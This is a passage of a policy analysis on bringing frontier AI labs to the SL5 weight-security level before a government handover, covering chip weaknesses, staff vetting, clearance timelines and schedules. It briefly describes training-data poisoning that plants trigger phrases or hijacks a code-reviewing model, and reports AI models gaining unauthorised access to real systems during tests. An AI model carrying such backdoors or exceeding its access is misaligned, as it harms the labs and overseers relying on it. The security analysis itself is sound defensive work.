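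Signatures can't stop an attacker from running several approved operations, each harmless by itself, in an order that leaks the weights. The draft calls this a composition attack and says that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it. One candidate solution is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the firmware checks the sequence of tasks as well as each task. Another is to combine many small operations into larger blocks and verify that the blocks leak nothing, individually or together. A lab could do that without waiting for chipmakers, but its software would become more complicated.

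The chips also have security gaps. In March 2026, the draft singled out NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, which rely on a protected area in the host's processor to isolate their memory and check their code. An attacker who breaks into that area also threatens the accelerator. Chipmakers' threat models also leave out physical attacks, which are among the main things that distinguish OC5 from lesser attackers. Newer chips may do better, but protections have to be in the design before manufacturing starts, so a government that takes over a lab's existing chips can't add them afterwards.

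Gekker and colleagues report similar problems with confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it. The more than 20 experts who helped choose their priorities ranked it fourth in importance. Most of the work so far concerns running finished models, although training exposes equally sensitive material. There is also no common standard for checking that the protected areas on different makers' chips are secure and working properly. If a lab and a government site use different hardware, the lab could therefore find it harder to check where it is sending the weights.

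In the longer run, Gekker and colleagues would like a "secure weight module", a sealed device that stores the weights, does all the calculations and has no general-purpose functions that an intruder could misuse. Outsiders could do little more than send it questions and receive answers. They think the full device is probably several years from production, and cite estimates from leading firms that developing tamper resistance against states would alone take 18 months to four years. Even with a perfect module, a thief could collect many of the model's answers and train an imitation on them.

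Irregular, which employs several of the paper's authors, sells security testing to labs and governments, and the paper discloses that the company might profit from the recommendations. Two Irregular employees also contributed to the SL5 draft, so agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Still, the claims about chip gaps are technical, and NVIDIA or any competent rival could dispute them in public.

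### Poisoned data and distant sites

A network without outside connections still takes in training data, which an attacker may have tampered with. The data might teach a model to misbehave when it sees a particular phrase, or contain instructions meant to hijack a model that reviews code. Under the draft standard, all outside data stays in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and people review anything the screening flags. According to the draft, the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. It calls for labs to pay for research and to record which version of a detector screened which data, so that they can recheck the data when a better detector is available.

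This problem is harder for a new owner, because the lab may have taken in the model's training data before any such screening existed. Moving the weights to a perfectly secure building doesn't remove hidden behaviour already in them. The new owner would need the lab's records of what went into the model, and shielding can't make up for poor records.

The other large unsolved problem is securing the connections between distant data centres. Companies have begun to train single models across several sites because one site can't supply enough power. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which links distant sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train together almost in real time. They warn that such links expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers may intercept the traffic.

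This kind of training may be impossible under the SL5 design. Suppose two enclaves train a trillion-weight model together and exchange one complete set of updates a day, at two bytes per weight. Each sends 2 terabytes every 24 hours, an average of 185 megabits a second, so a connection limited to 1 megabit a second is 185 times too slow. Conventional training exchanges updates far more often than daily. The draft mentions, as a speculative idea, synchronising one type of training once a day by carrying drives between sites. That may work, but it is too uncertain to plan a multibillion-dollar project around yet.

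The draft requires at least two encryption devices from different suppliers on each of the outer network's slower links, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Even so, it leaves open whether any long-distance connection can be safe from a leading state. The devices must be certified to at least level 3 of a US standard called FIPS 140-3. In discussing tamper resistance, Gekker and colleagues note that this standard wasn't designed explicitly with state attackers in mind. Government agencies and their contractors can use stronger equipment approved by the National Security Agency, which would give a government receiver one technical advantage over a private lab.

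This is a serious constraint for a joint project like Belfield's, which might have training sites in several countries. The partners could concentrate training at one huge site, but they would have to settle which country hosts it. They could train a different model at each site. Or they could allow faster links between sites and accept a lower level of security, in which case they should not describe the project as SL5.

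### What the other standards leave out

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) gives governments reasons not to accept the ordinary security audit certificates that labs will often have. It examined how well widely used standards, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, fit a data centre that one company uses only to train frontier models. It found that the standards work for the environments they were written for, but were not designed for AI training.

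Much of the mismatch arises because conventional defences inspect data as it enters or leaves, whereas a training cluster moves huge volumes between its own accelerators, on connections that have no inspection points. Checkpoints, the snapshots a lab saves during a long training run so that it can resume after a failure, are another weakness because each one is a portable copy of the model. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that existing standards don't cover them sufficiently. In a handover, an inventory that lists only the finished model could therefore miss dozens of files that are nearly as valuable. The Foundation also notes that, outside classified settings, data-centre standards rarely require enough protection against leaked signals.

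It recommends starting from the strictest SP 800-53 controls and adding what AI training needs. The SL5 draft, published a month later, also adds to SP 800-53 but goes much further on buildings and chips.

The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson, issued for comment in July 2026, has a narrower purpose. It compares AI data centres with the supercomputers for which NIST already has security guidance, to find the differences. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a separate effort. It describes four zones, for computing, storage, management and access, with a gateway in the access zone that handles requests from outside. An SL5 site would have no such gateway to the public. The SL5 draft requires a hardware limit on outgoing data, while the NIST draft says only that some high-security sites can limit the rate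 at their gateways.

Guo and Tomlinson's paper is more thorough than the SL5 draft on certain everyday weaknesses. Servers contain a small management processor that lets administrators restart or reconfigure them remotely, independently of the operating system. Whoever controls it can change the firmware and may then attack the rest of the machine. The SL5 draft addresses this mostly indirectly, by specifying accelerators that keep out their host machine, whoever controls it. Guo and Tomlinson also describe accelerators that fail to clear their memory between users, and attacks that corrupt a model by disturbing the memory of the chip it runs on. All of these weaknesses matter to a receiver that inherits used machines, since firmware implants can survive a complete reinstallation of the software.

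The NIST draft sets no security levels, so a transfer agreement couldn't use it as a pass-or-fail test for a site. NIST guidelines also don't apply to national security systems unless the responsible federal officials expressly approve. If a government took over a lab and designated its machines as national security systems, the guidelines might stop applying, and the agreement would have to specify which rules replaced them and from what date.

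## Vetting staff before a handover

Buildings, networks and chips can keep outsiders away from a model's weights, but the lab still has to let some people in to sign the code that runs in a weight enclave, replace failed machines and approve exports. These people don't need to break through the defences, because their jobs require access. A dishonest engineer who can sign code could approve a program that leaks the weights slowly, and would probably know which alarms to avoid.

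A handover gives more people this kind of access, including the receiver's administrators and the builders of a new site. Some of the lab's staff may also resent the change, because they joined a company and don't want to work for a government. Those who resign take their knowledge with them. RAND notes that AI know-how exists in code, documents, conversations and human expertise, which makes it far harder to contain than weights. A foreign intelligence service could approach former staff who left angry or current staff who regret staying.

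The usual warning signs also become less useful. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* repeats NIST's observation that a pattern of disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues precedes some insider crimes. A lab's security team might have five such employees to investigate in an ordinary year and 500 after an unpopular takeover. Nearly all of the 500 would be harmless, and investigating them would give them another grievance.

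### The cases of 2026

Mint reports that in January 2026, a US court convicted a former Google software engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In early October, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident. Prosecutors say that in late September he hid a custom-built audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Investigators who searched his home and devices reportedly found similar components and photographs of other areas inside OpenAI. The company dismissed him after the arrest. The allegations have not been proven in court, and none of those reported involves a foreign government.

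A weight enclave would not have prevented either case, because the Google engineer took documents and the recorder would have captured conversations. The SL5 rules for Red Zones require an escort for anyone without the highest clearance. That might have helped at OpenAI, but only if its executives had held their meetings in a Red Zone.

The labs have responded by hiring former counterintelligence staff, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and since August 2025 a man with nearly 24 years at the FBI has run its corporate security. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its own staff. In its stock market filing, Anthropic says that people using false identities have applied for jobs there and warns that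 state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join.

These hires know from experience how foreign intelligence services work, but they no longer have the legal powers of their old jobs. A former FBI agent at OpenAI, for example, can't look up an applicant in the FBI's files.

### Five tiers of trust

The SL5 draft assigns every position at a lab to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to protected models and critical systems. Each level adds obligations to those of the level before it.

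| Level | Checks | Monitoring | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary corporate access | Disclosure form and basic checks, repeated every 18 months | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Non-disclosure agreement and notice of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Deeper than SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper again | Closer | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
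| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and referees | Closer again | Two-person approval; notice of travel |
| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | The same interviews, with rescreening every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after they leave |

Escorts in a Red Zone must be SenL-5 staff. Even a SenL-4 engineer needs an escort at all times, and the lab logs everything an escorted person does.

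Dual authorisation, the two-person rule for exporting weights, also covers other operations on them. The lab can enforce it cryptographically, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. The rule is probably more useful than any improvement in background checks. Suppose a lab has 300 people at SenL-5 and two of them secretly work for the same foreign service. If the lab picks both approvers at random from this group, only one of the 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 possible pairs consists of both spies. Over 1,000 operations, the chance of picking that pair at least once is about 2%.

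If staff can choose their partners, two spies will choose each other, so NIST suggests rotating duties. A spy with a careless partner doesn't need a second spy. During a handover, many pairs would be one person from the lab and one from the government who had met that month, and the newcomer might approve things without understanding them.

### What an employer can find out

At every level, employees fill in what the draft calls a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's long questionnaire for security clearances. The lab then checks the answers against sources a private company may lawfully use.

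Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, by a former CIA and National Security Agency executive, describes how the government vets applicants. Investigators may look into an applicant's finances, foreign contacts, travel and drug use, and interview employers, neighbours, friends and family. A lab could ask many of the same questions, but the government can also check the answers against its secret files on foreign agents and prosecute people who lie to its investigators. CIA applicants also take a polygraph test, which is of uncertain value, while US law stops most private employers from using one in hiring.

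State law may restrict a lab further. The draft leaves open whether the monitoring it proposes is feasible in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, or in Illinois, which restricts the use of biometric data. It also leaves open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to the same standard. Government vetting doesn't solve this, because the United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens. A lab that depends on foreign researchers could lose their help with its best models, as Anthropic did when the order of June 2026 barred its foreign employees from two of them.

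The draft describes its five levels as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance. Its first open question is whether private vetting is sufficient for SL5 at all, and it suggests that labs may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal authority. The SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening*, which appears to be a later revision, states more definitely that a formal government partnership gives "the strongest assurance" and that the private levels are for labs without one.

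The doubt seems justified, at least for the custodians. An OC5 operation has 1,000 people and several years, which is enough to build a false identity that survives a commercial background check or to find and threaten an employee's relatives abroad. A government may know that an applicant's former professor recruits for a foreign intelligence service, which a lab has little chance of finding out.

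There is still a reasonable case for private vetting. The lab can start it immediately and include foreign staff. It repeats the checks every 13 to 18 months, whereas the US government's old system reinvestigated people about every five years. The government has since moved to continuous automated checks, which cover roughly 984,000 people in industry. Private vetting also keeps the government from deciding who may work at the lab. An official who can refuse clearances could remove engineers who oppose the takeover. The government would have less of this power if it only shared warnings about particular applicants, but the lab would often have to act on warnings it couldn't check.

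### Klaus Fuchs

Even governments can miss a lot when they vet staff, as the Manhattan Project shows. Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who had joined the Communist Party before he fled to Britain in 1933. He began work on the British atomic bomb project in 1941. MI5, the British security service, allowed this despite having reports of his communist past, and he contacted Soviet intelligence the same year. In late 1943 he went to the United States with a British team, and the Americans accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable. He moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, and in June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

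MI5 vetted Klaus Fuchs after the war and cleared him again. In January 1950 he confessed to spying, after American codebreakers had found references to him in Soviet messages, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

MI5 already had the important fact but gave it too little weight, so a longer questionnaire would hardly have helped. Britain badly needed physicists. A government that takes over a lab will similarly need the few dozen people who understand how to train the lab's next model, and it will be tempted to find reasons to clear them. The Americans relied on Britain's check, which should worry anyone planning an international project, where each partner might vet its own staff and vouch for them to the others.

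The SL5 rules would have dealt with only part of what Fuchs did. Two-person approval makes it hard for one employee to copy a weights file. But much of what Fuchs gave away was in his head, and bandwidth limits don't stop researchers from passing on what they remember. The main way to protect ideas is to let fewer people learn each one, which slows the research.

We can't infer how often vetting fails from one famous failure, since the spies it rejected or deterred are mostly unknown. But even fairly reliable vetting can leave a large risk. Suppose a foreign service has three agents among the candidates for SenL-5, and vetting catches each with probability c, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − c³, which is 88% if vetting catches half of them, 49% if it catches 80%, and 14% if it catches 95%. Vetting also can't catch someone who is honest when interviewed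 but takes a bribe two years later. A receiver should therefore assume that the final team includes a spy, and design the work accordingly.

### How long clearances take

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most US background investigations. Published processing times differ a lot, partly because some leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

| Process | Days | Cases covered |
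|---|---|---|
| High-risk posts across government, including Top Secret, January to March 2026 | 148 | Fastest 90% |
| The same posts, April to June 2026 (projected) | 146 | Fastest 90% |
| Target for these posts | 75 | Fastest 90% |
| Top Secret for industry, October to December 2025 | 227 | Fastest 90% |
| Top Secret for industry, reported in September 2026 | 243 | All |
| Preliminary decision for high-risk posts, April to June 2026 | 24 | Agencies that report it |

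The government-wide figures come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The industry figures are DCSA's, as reported by the trade site ClearanceJobs. The site's *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives the figure of 227 days. ClearanceJobs later broke the 243 days down into 20 for starting the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication, the decision based on the investigators' findings. DCSA changed its method between the two figures, so the rise from 227 to 243 may not mean that the process got slower.

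None of these numbers is very reliable. The council's main report puts DCSA's pending investigations at 121,000 for April to June, but a companion document, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), gives over 152,000. Congress's audit office, the GAO, notes that a 2023 review found that several intelligence organisations were not recording clearance times accurately.

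To go faster, the agency uses AI to make many tiny decisions and then brings the result to a human, according to *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). But even if the investigation took no time, the other two stages would still add up to 146 days. Automated adjudication, which some agencies already use for simpler cases, could shorten that time, but a well-prepared foreign agent would try to look like a simple case.

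### Clearing 300 people

Suppose 300 people need top-level clearance, none of them has one, and a core team of 100 could run the model. Clearances run in parallel, so 300 people don't take 300 times as long as one. The lab still has to prepare each application, and a government agency has to sponsor it. If they manage 25 a week and put the core team first, the last of the core team apply after four weeks and the last of the 300 after twelve. Adding the processing time gives these estimates for an average person in the last batch:

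| Processing time per person | Core team of 100 | All 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 243 days (industry, all cases) | 271 days, about 9 months | 327 days, about 11 months |
| 148 days (government, fastest 90%) | 176 days, about 6 months | 232 days, nearly 8 months |
| 75 days (government target, fastest 90%) | 103 days, over 3 months | 159 days, about 5 months |

The industry row fits a lab that stays a company under contract, and the government rows fit one whose staff become federal employees. Vetting some people will take far longer than these estimates. In April to June, DCSA's high-risk investigations averaged 82 days overall and 67 days for the fastest 90%, which implies an average of about 217 days for the slowest 10%. Thirty of the 300 would be in that group, and they might include someone essential, such as the only engineer who understands a recurring fault in the training cluster. Access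 to specially restricted intelligence, which RAND describes as a designation on top of Top Secret, could add further delay.

If the president ordered the handover to happen in 90 days and clearances took as long as the industry average, few if any of the core team would have theirs by then.

The government could rely on preliminary decisions, which take about 24 days and let people start work while the investigation continues. The council estimates that about 80% of workers start this way. These decisions rest on forms, fingerprints and a few productive record checks, so they would be unlikely to stop a prepared spy. The SL5 draft allows provisional access only with extra safeguards. Temporary access can also last longer than intended. Homeland Security Newswire relays a report that an aide worked at the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process.

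Bringing in people who already have clearances would be faster. Such transfers take about two days within the Department of War, although contractors complain that unresolved alerts from continuous vetting have kept some cleared employees from moving to new programmes, ExecutiveGov reports. The newcomers wouldn't know the model, but they could escort the lab's engineers. Thirty cleared people working 40 hours each would provide 1,200 hours a week. Keeping two of them in the Red Zone around the clock would take 336 of those hours, and the remaining 864 would be enough to escort about 22 engineers one-to-one, less than a quarter of the core team. An escort who can't read the code also wouldn't recognise a malicious change to it.

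The government could instead leave the lab's existing staff in charge of the machines until the core team has its clearances. It would then have legal authority after 90 days but depend for another six months on people it hasn't finished vetting.

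## How far the labs are from the level and how many years remain

Clearances take months, but other parts of SL5 take years. How long a handover would have to wait for those parts depends on how secure the labs already are, which outsiders know only roughly.

### The labs' current rating

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had been rated at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah. The Reuters story doesn't identify the two people, the assessors or the systems assessed.

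It would help to know which systems "at or just below SL3" describes, because a lab could keep one copy of its weights at SL3 and another at SL2. The phrase might refer to the average security of all the copies or to the security of the weakest one, which a thief would look for.

Brianna Rosen, the only person who has publicly put her name to the rating, told the Financial Times that "Anthropic and OpenAI are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She has studied the companies' security practices and now heads research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, according to a Taiwanese account of the FT article, 聯合新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*. Rosen also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and security expertise with the labs, which gives her some reason to describe them as weak without that help, but one of the labs largely agrees with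 her.

According to Gupta, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company's protections are not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. SL3 is supposed to protect against an employee who steals weights without outside help. If "sophisticated insiders" includes such employees, Anthropic has in effect said that it isn't fully at SL3. If the phrase means only people working for a foreign intelligence service, Anthropic could be at SL3 but would still be short of SL4.

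The evidence on OpenAI is weaker because it comes only from the two anonymous sources and Rosen. The Financial Times rating doesn't cover Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic believes no leading developer has reached the level needed against states, but a competitor's opinion is weak evidence.

Two incidents from 2026 give some idea of what the ratings mean in practice. In April, an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, and that for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. The contractors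 didn't get any model weights or enter the core networks.

The barrier around the weights held, and the company responded quickly. But a few contractors with no state backing had used a top model for weeks, and the company apparently found out only because somebody told it. An intelligence service with the same access would have taken care to prevent such a tip-off.

In the other incident, Anthropic's own models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to "a failure of operational security". Both incidents suggest that the labs still have to fix ordinary weaknesses in suppliers and settings, which a state would try to exploit before attempting anything more sophisticated. Neither incident is much evidence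 of how well the labs would resist an OC5 attack.

A government considering a handover would want better evidence than this. On the day of the Financial Times report, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. With that access, evaluators could rate the security of each place where a lab keeps its weights, and whoever is taking control could recheck the weakest ones before the transfer.

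### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) explains how version 3 divides them in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic continues to apply its ASL-3 protections to its models and must now guard against insider threats. ASL-3 comes from Anthropic's own scale and isn't the same as RAND's SL3. For the industry as a whole, the policy names RAND's SL4 and recommends guarding against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

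Anthropic therefore recommends a security level that it hasn't reached itself, according to the December rating. A company can honestly and reasonably want a rule for everyone that it wouldn't adopt alone. But a receiver shouldn't assume from the recommendation that the site it is about to take over meets that level.

The policy also changes often. Anthropic adopted version 1 in September 2023, version 2 in October 2024 and version 3 in February 2026, and had reached version 3.4 by July. Mowshowitz calls the commitments that matter most "soft". If a transfer agreement referred to "Anthropic's security policy" without a version number, its requirements could change before the handover.

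Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap contains more concrete plans. By 1 July 2027, the company aims to make a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements, which would considerably harden its internal systems against attacks on the weights or the training. It also runs "moonshot" research projects on unusual ways to reach much higher security, because the world's best-resourced attackers may target it "at some point in the future". That wording seems to understate the urgency, since those attackers may already be targeting it.

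On 19 October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security, explaining that it is building more of its own data centres and running more of its software directly on physical servers. The timing is useful because shielding, guard posts and interlocking doors are much cheaper to include in a building's plans than to add to a finished building. On the same day, Anthropic recorded that it had met one goal, for testing its own defences, ahead of the January 2027 deadline. One of the moonshots has also produced a prototype that checks whether anyone has tampered with the text going into and out of a model. While building it, Anthropic began to cryptographically sign all such traffic inside the company, which has so far caught one rare and harmless glitch.

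None of this is a plan to reach SL5 by a given date. The July 2027 target is for general improvement, and a company could fix most of a long list of problems and still keep its weights on a network that a state can break into.

### Six weeks of delay

Anthropic went further at the end of November by postponing its next model's pretraining, the first and main stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay was "primarily" to gain time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

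The company has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. More than 100 employees are moving to safety and security projects, in addition to several dozen who moved earlier. The clusters sound like a step towards the weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard, but they may still be connected to other networks, and an enclave protects weights mainly by being isolated.

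By Amodei's estimate, US labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of such a lead, so giving it up is a real sacrifice and shows that a lab will slow down for security when its leaders want to. But six weeks is too short to close most of the gap between the labs and SL5. Engineers can fix software and tighten permissions in that time, but they can't put up a shielded building. If pretraining starts in January 2027, the model's weights will spend their first months, and probably their whole commercially useful life, at sites below SL5.

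Money may be less of an obstacle than it was. Security experts told the Financial Times that the labs' weak protection reflected financial costs, competitive pressure and a lack of government involvement. But Anthropic's stock market flotation on 19 November brought in $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Nevo estimates that full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay. Investors evidently didn't panic, but share prices move for many reasons, so the rise hardly proves that they like security.

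### What separates SL3 from SL5

A lab at SL3 has two levels to climb, and RAND requires every measure from the lower levels at SL5 as well. It also warns that cost and effort rise steeply with each level. Some of the additions that would take the most work are these:

| Area | Required at SL4 | Added at SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Only approved programs may run, with proof of where each came from and how it was built | Software only from the lab itself or an extremely reliable source |
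| Hardware | Critical protections built into hardware | Mathematical proof that key components work as designed; the same strict limits on suppliers |
| Testing | Regular attempts to steal the lab's own weights | A continuous search for crucial flaws that nobody has yet reported |
| Keys | Tight control over who can use them | No way to recover a lost key |
| Access | Inspections, integrity tests and a ban on unauthorised devices | Supervision of everyone, and personal protection for executives and staff who handle secrets |
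| Priorities | Preventing leaks comes before other goals | Security comes before keeping the system running |

The rule on keys exists because a thief could also use any spare means of access, but it would need special care in a handover. If the only people who can unlock the weights resign on the day the government takes over, the government may own a file that nobody can open. The parties would have to create new keys and test them before the old custodians leave.

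The last row is about staff habits. When a training run fails, the quickest way to find the fault may be to plug an engineer's laptop into the isolated network. RAND gives almost exactly this case as something an SL5 site must refuse. A lab can write the rule in an afternoon, but staff who have spent years restarting failed runs as fast as possible will need much longer to accept it.

Supplier limits could be the hardest to meet. Modern software contains code from hundreds of outside projects, and a data centre contains parts from many manufacturers. Replacing or checking all of it would take even a rich company a long time, and for some hardware there may be no supplier that counts as extremely reliable. RAND says it avoided measures that needed novel research or might not be feasible, but the draft SL5 standard leaves some problems to future research.

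### The published estimates

Secondary accounts credit RAND with an estimate of about five years to reach SL5. RAND's own description of SL5 and the conclusion of its report are much more cautious and give no number. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible", expected the full set of measures to require help from the national security community, and said that some of the efforts "may require years". The five-year figure is useful for planning, but anyone who uses it should also mention the need for state help, because a lab without it might take longer or never reach SL5.

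The SL5 Task Force is more optimistic. It wants labs to be prepared by 2028 or 2029, so that they can switch on SL5 protection within six months of deciding to. This is a target for a group of volunteers and companies to work towards rather than a forecast.

The other estimates cover only parts of the job. They put RAND's SL3 controls at six to twelve months, and the tamper-resistant hardware that Gekker and colleagues discuss at 18 months to four years. Nevo's plan sets out the order of the work, starting with pilot sites.

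These figures differ mostly because they measure different things. The estimate of six to twelve months is for reaching SL3, which is roughly where the Financial Times puts OpenAI and Anthropic now. The Task Force's six months begin only after years of preparation. A lab's claim to be "six months from SL5" would be badly misleading unless it already had the building, the chips and the cleared staff in place.

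A government site such as Los Alamos already has guards, classified networks and people with clearances, which a lab in San Francisco has to acquire. But its accelerators are probably no better than the lab's, because both buy from the same few manufacturers. The receiving site could therefore finish nearly everything else and still be waiting for the same chips as the lab.

To secure an existing data centre, a lab would have to seal walls and reroute cables around machines it needs every day, or shut them down. A new site avoids this, but the lab has to find land, power and builders first, and its weights stay at the old site in the meantime. Building new is probably faster for a lab that is going to expand anyway.

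A lab that is ready to activate SL5 still has weaker defences around its weights during the six months of activation. An attacker who got into the network years ago may still be there when the new protections go live, perhaps in the firmware of a machine the lab has moved into its new enclave. If someone copied the weights before activation, SL5 protects only later models. The six months are therefore best understood as the time until a lab can begin to protect new secrets at that level.

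### Counting back from March 2028

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, meaning AI that can do much of the work of improving AI, by March 2028. That is a sensible date to count back from, because a rival state would want such a system badly enough to mount a top-priority operation to get it, and a government might take control of the lab then.

The latest start date for a piece of work is the deadline minus the time the work takes. The last column of this table shows when the work would finish if it began on 1 December 2026.

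| Work | Time needed | Latest start for 1 March 2028 | Finish if started in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SL5, by the five-year figure | 60 months | March 2023 | December 2031 |
| Tamper-resistant hardware, slow estimate | 48 months | March 2024 | December 2030 |
| Tamper-resistant hardware, fast estimate | 18 months | September 2026 | June 2028 |
| Top-level clearances for 300 people | 327 days | April 2027 | October 2027 |
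| Top-level clearances for a core team of 100 | 271 days | June 2027 | August 2027 |
| Switching on a site that is fully prepared | 6 months | September 2027 | No site is prepared |

To finish in time, a five-year programme had to start by March 2023, the year before RAND defined SL5. Even on the fast estimate, work on tamper-resistant hardware had to start by September 2026. Clearances are the only slow item in the table that a lab could still start in time, so labs have good reason to start them.

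In theory, a prepared lab could wait until September 2027 to decide and still have SL5 by OpenAI's date of March 2028. But the Task Force doesn't expect labs to be prepared by then, so even if everything goes right, its plan, the most optimistic one published, misses that date. If labs reached the Task Force's target at the start of 2028 and decided the same day, they would have SL5 in July 2028, four months late. If they reached it at the end of 2029, they would have SL5 in June 2030, more than two years late.

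AI companies often miss their target dates, and a delay would change this a lot. If the automated researcher arrived in March 2030, a lab would need to be ready by September 2029, which falls within the Task Force's range. The five-year programme would still be late, because it should have begun in March 2025.

Anthropic thinks that automated AI research could arrive as soon as early 2027, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives this as the reason its roadmap goals are set for around that time. If it does, Anthropic's July 2027 hardening target might come a few months too late. A lab that wanted SL5 by January 2027 would have had to be prepared in July 2026. Early 2027 is an early possibility rather than a prediction, but a government can't plan on the assumption that the labs' own early dates are wrong.

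### The items that set the date

Most of this work can happen at the same time, so adding up the rows of the table would greatly overstate the total. The slowest piece of work sets the date. If a lab starts everything at once, the total is

T = max(t₁, t₂, t₃, …) + a

where each t is the time for one piece of work and a is the time to switch everything on at the end.

Suppose software changes take a year, clearances take 11 months, a shielded building takes two years from design to opening, and tamper-resistant hardware takes 18 months to four years. The figures for software and the building are assumptions. If activation then takes six months, a lab that started in December 2026 would finish between June 2029 and June 2031. The building sets the earlier date and the hardware sets the later one. Clearances don't affect either date if the applications are submitted in time.

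This is probably still too optimistic, because the sum includes no time for manufacturing the new chips in large numbers once they are developed and doesn't allow for a failed inspection.

A lab that can't get tamper-resistant chips might rely on guards and walls instead. RAND warns that strong protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another, but this case may be a partial exception, because a thief has to get into the room before opening a chip. With a strict two-person rule and good searches at the door, a lab could perhaps accept ordinary accelerators for a few years. The date in the example would then depend on the building, and the range would narrow to June 2029. Repair staff are the people most able to defeat this arrangement, because they handle the machines every day.

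Labs should start on SL5 before they finish SL4. RAND generally recommends completing each level first, since a lab with weak basic security gains little from an expensive shielded room. But it advises organisations that need several levels within a few years to find the slow measures from the higher levels and start those in parallel.

If a lab spends a year completing SL4 before ordering the building for SL5, every date above slips by a year. If it orders the building now and later decides that SL4 is enough, it has an expensive data centre with more physical security than it needs. Nobody should be sure that SL5 will be necessary by 2029, but a lab can justify the design work, clearance applications and serious talks with its chip suppliers without being sure.

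### Whether AI can shorten the work

Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur. Amodei considers this typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is also helping the company replace outside software with its own, which could help it meet one of the hardest SL5 requirements, the strict limit on software suppliers. A few years ago, rewriting so much code would have looked hopeless for a company with products to ship.

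The 18,000 fixes don't reveal how many problems are left or how serious they were. A receiver could get a rough idea by having two teams search the same system separately before anyone repairs it. If one team finds 900 flaws, the other finds 600, and 540 of these are the same, the estimated total is

900 × 600 / 540 = 1,000

Together the teams have found 960 flaws, so about 40 remain. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Two teams using the same AI model would tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, which would make the estimate of remaining flaws too low. A state with its own methods would be looking for the flaws that both teams missed.

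A lab also needs to be able to trust whatever writes its new code. If it has its model rewrite its security software, it gives a great deal of access to a potential insider threat. People would have to review the most critical parts, and they read code much more slowly than Claude writes it.

Even a perfect AI programmer would speed up only some of the work. If a programme takes L months, and AI makes a share x of it s times as fast, the new length is

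L × (1 − x + x/s)

For a five-year programme, this gives:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 53 months | 47 months |
| 50% | 45 months | 33 months |
| 75% | 38 months | 20 months |

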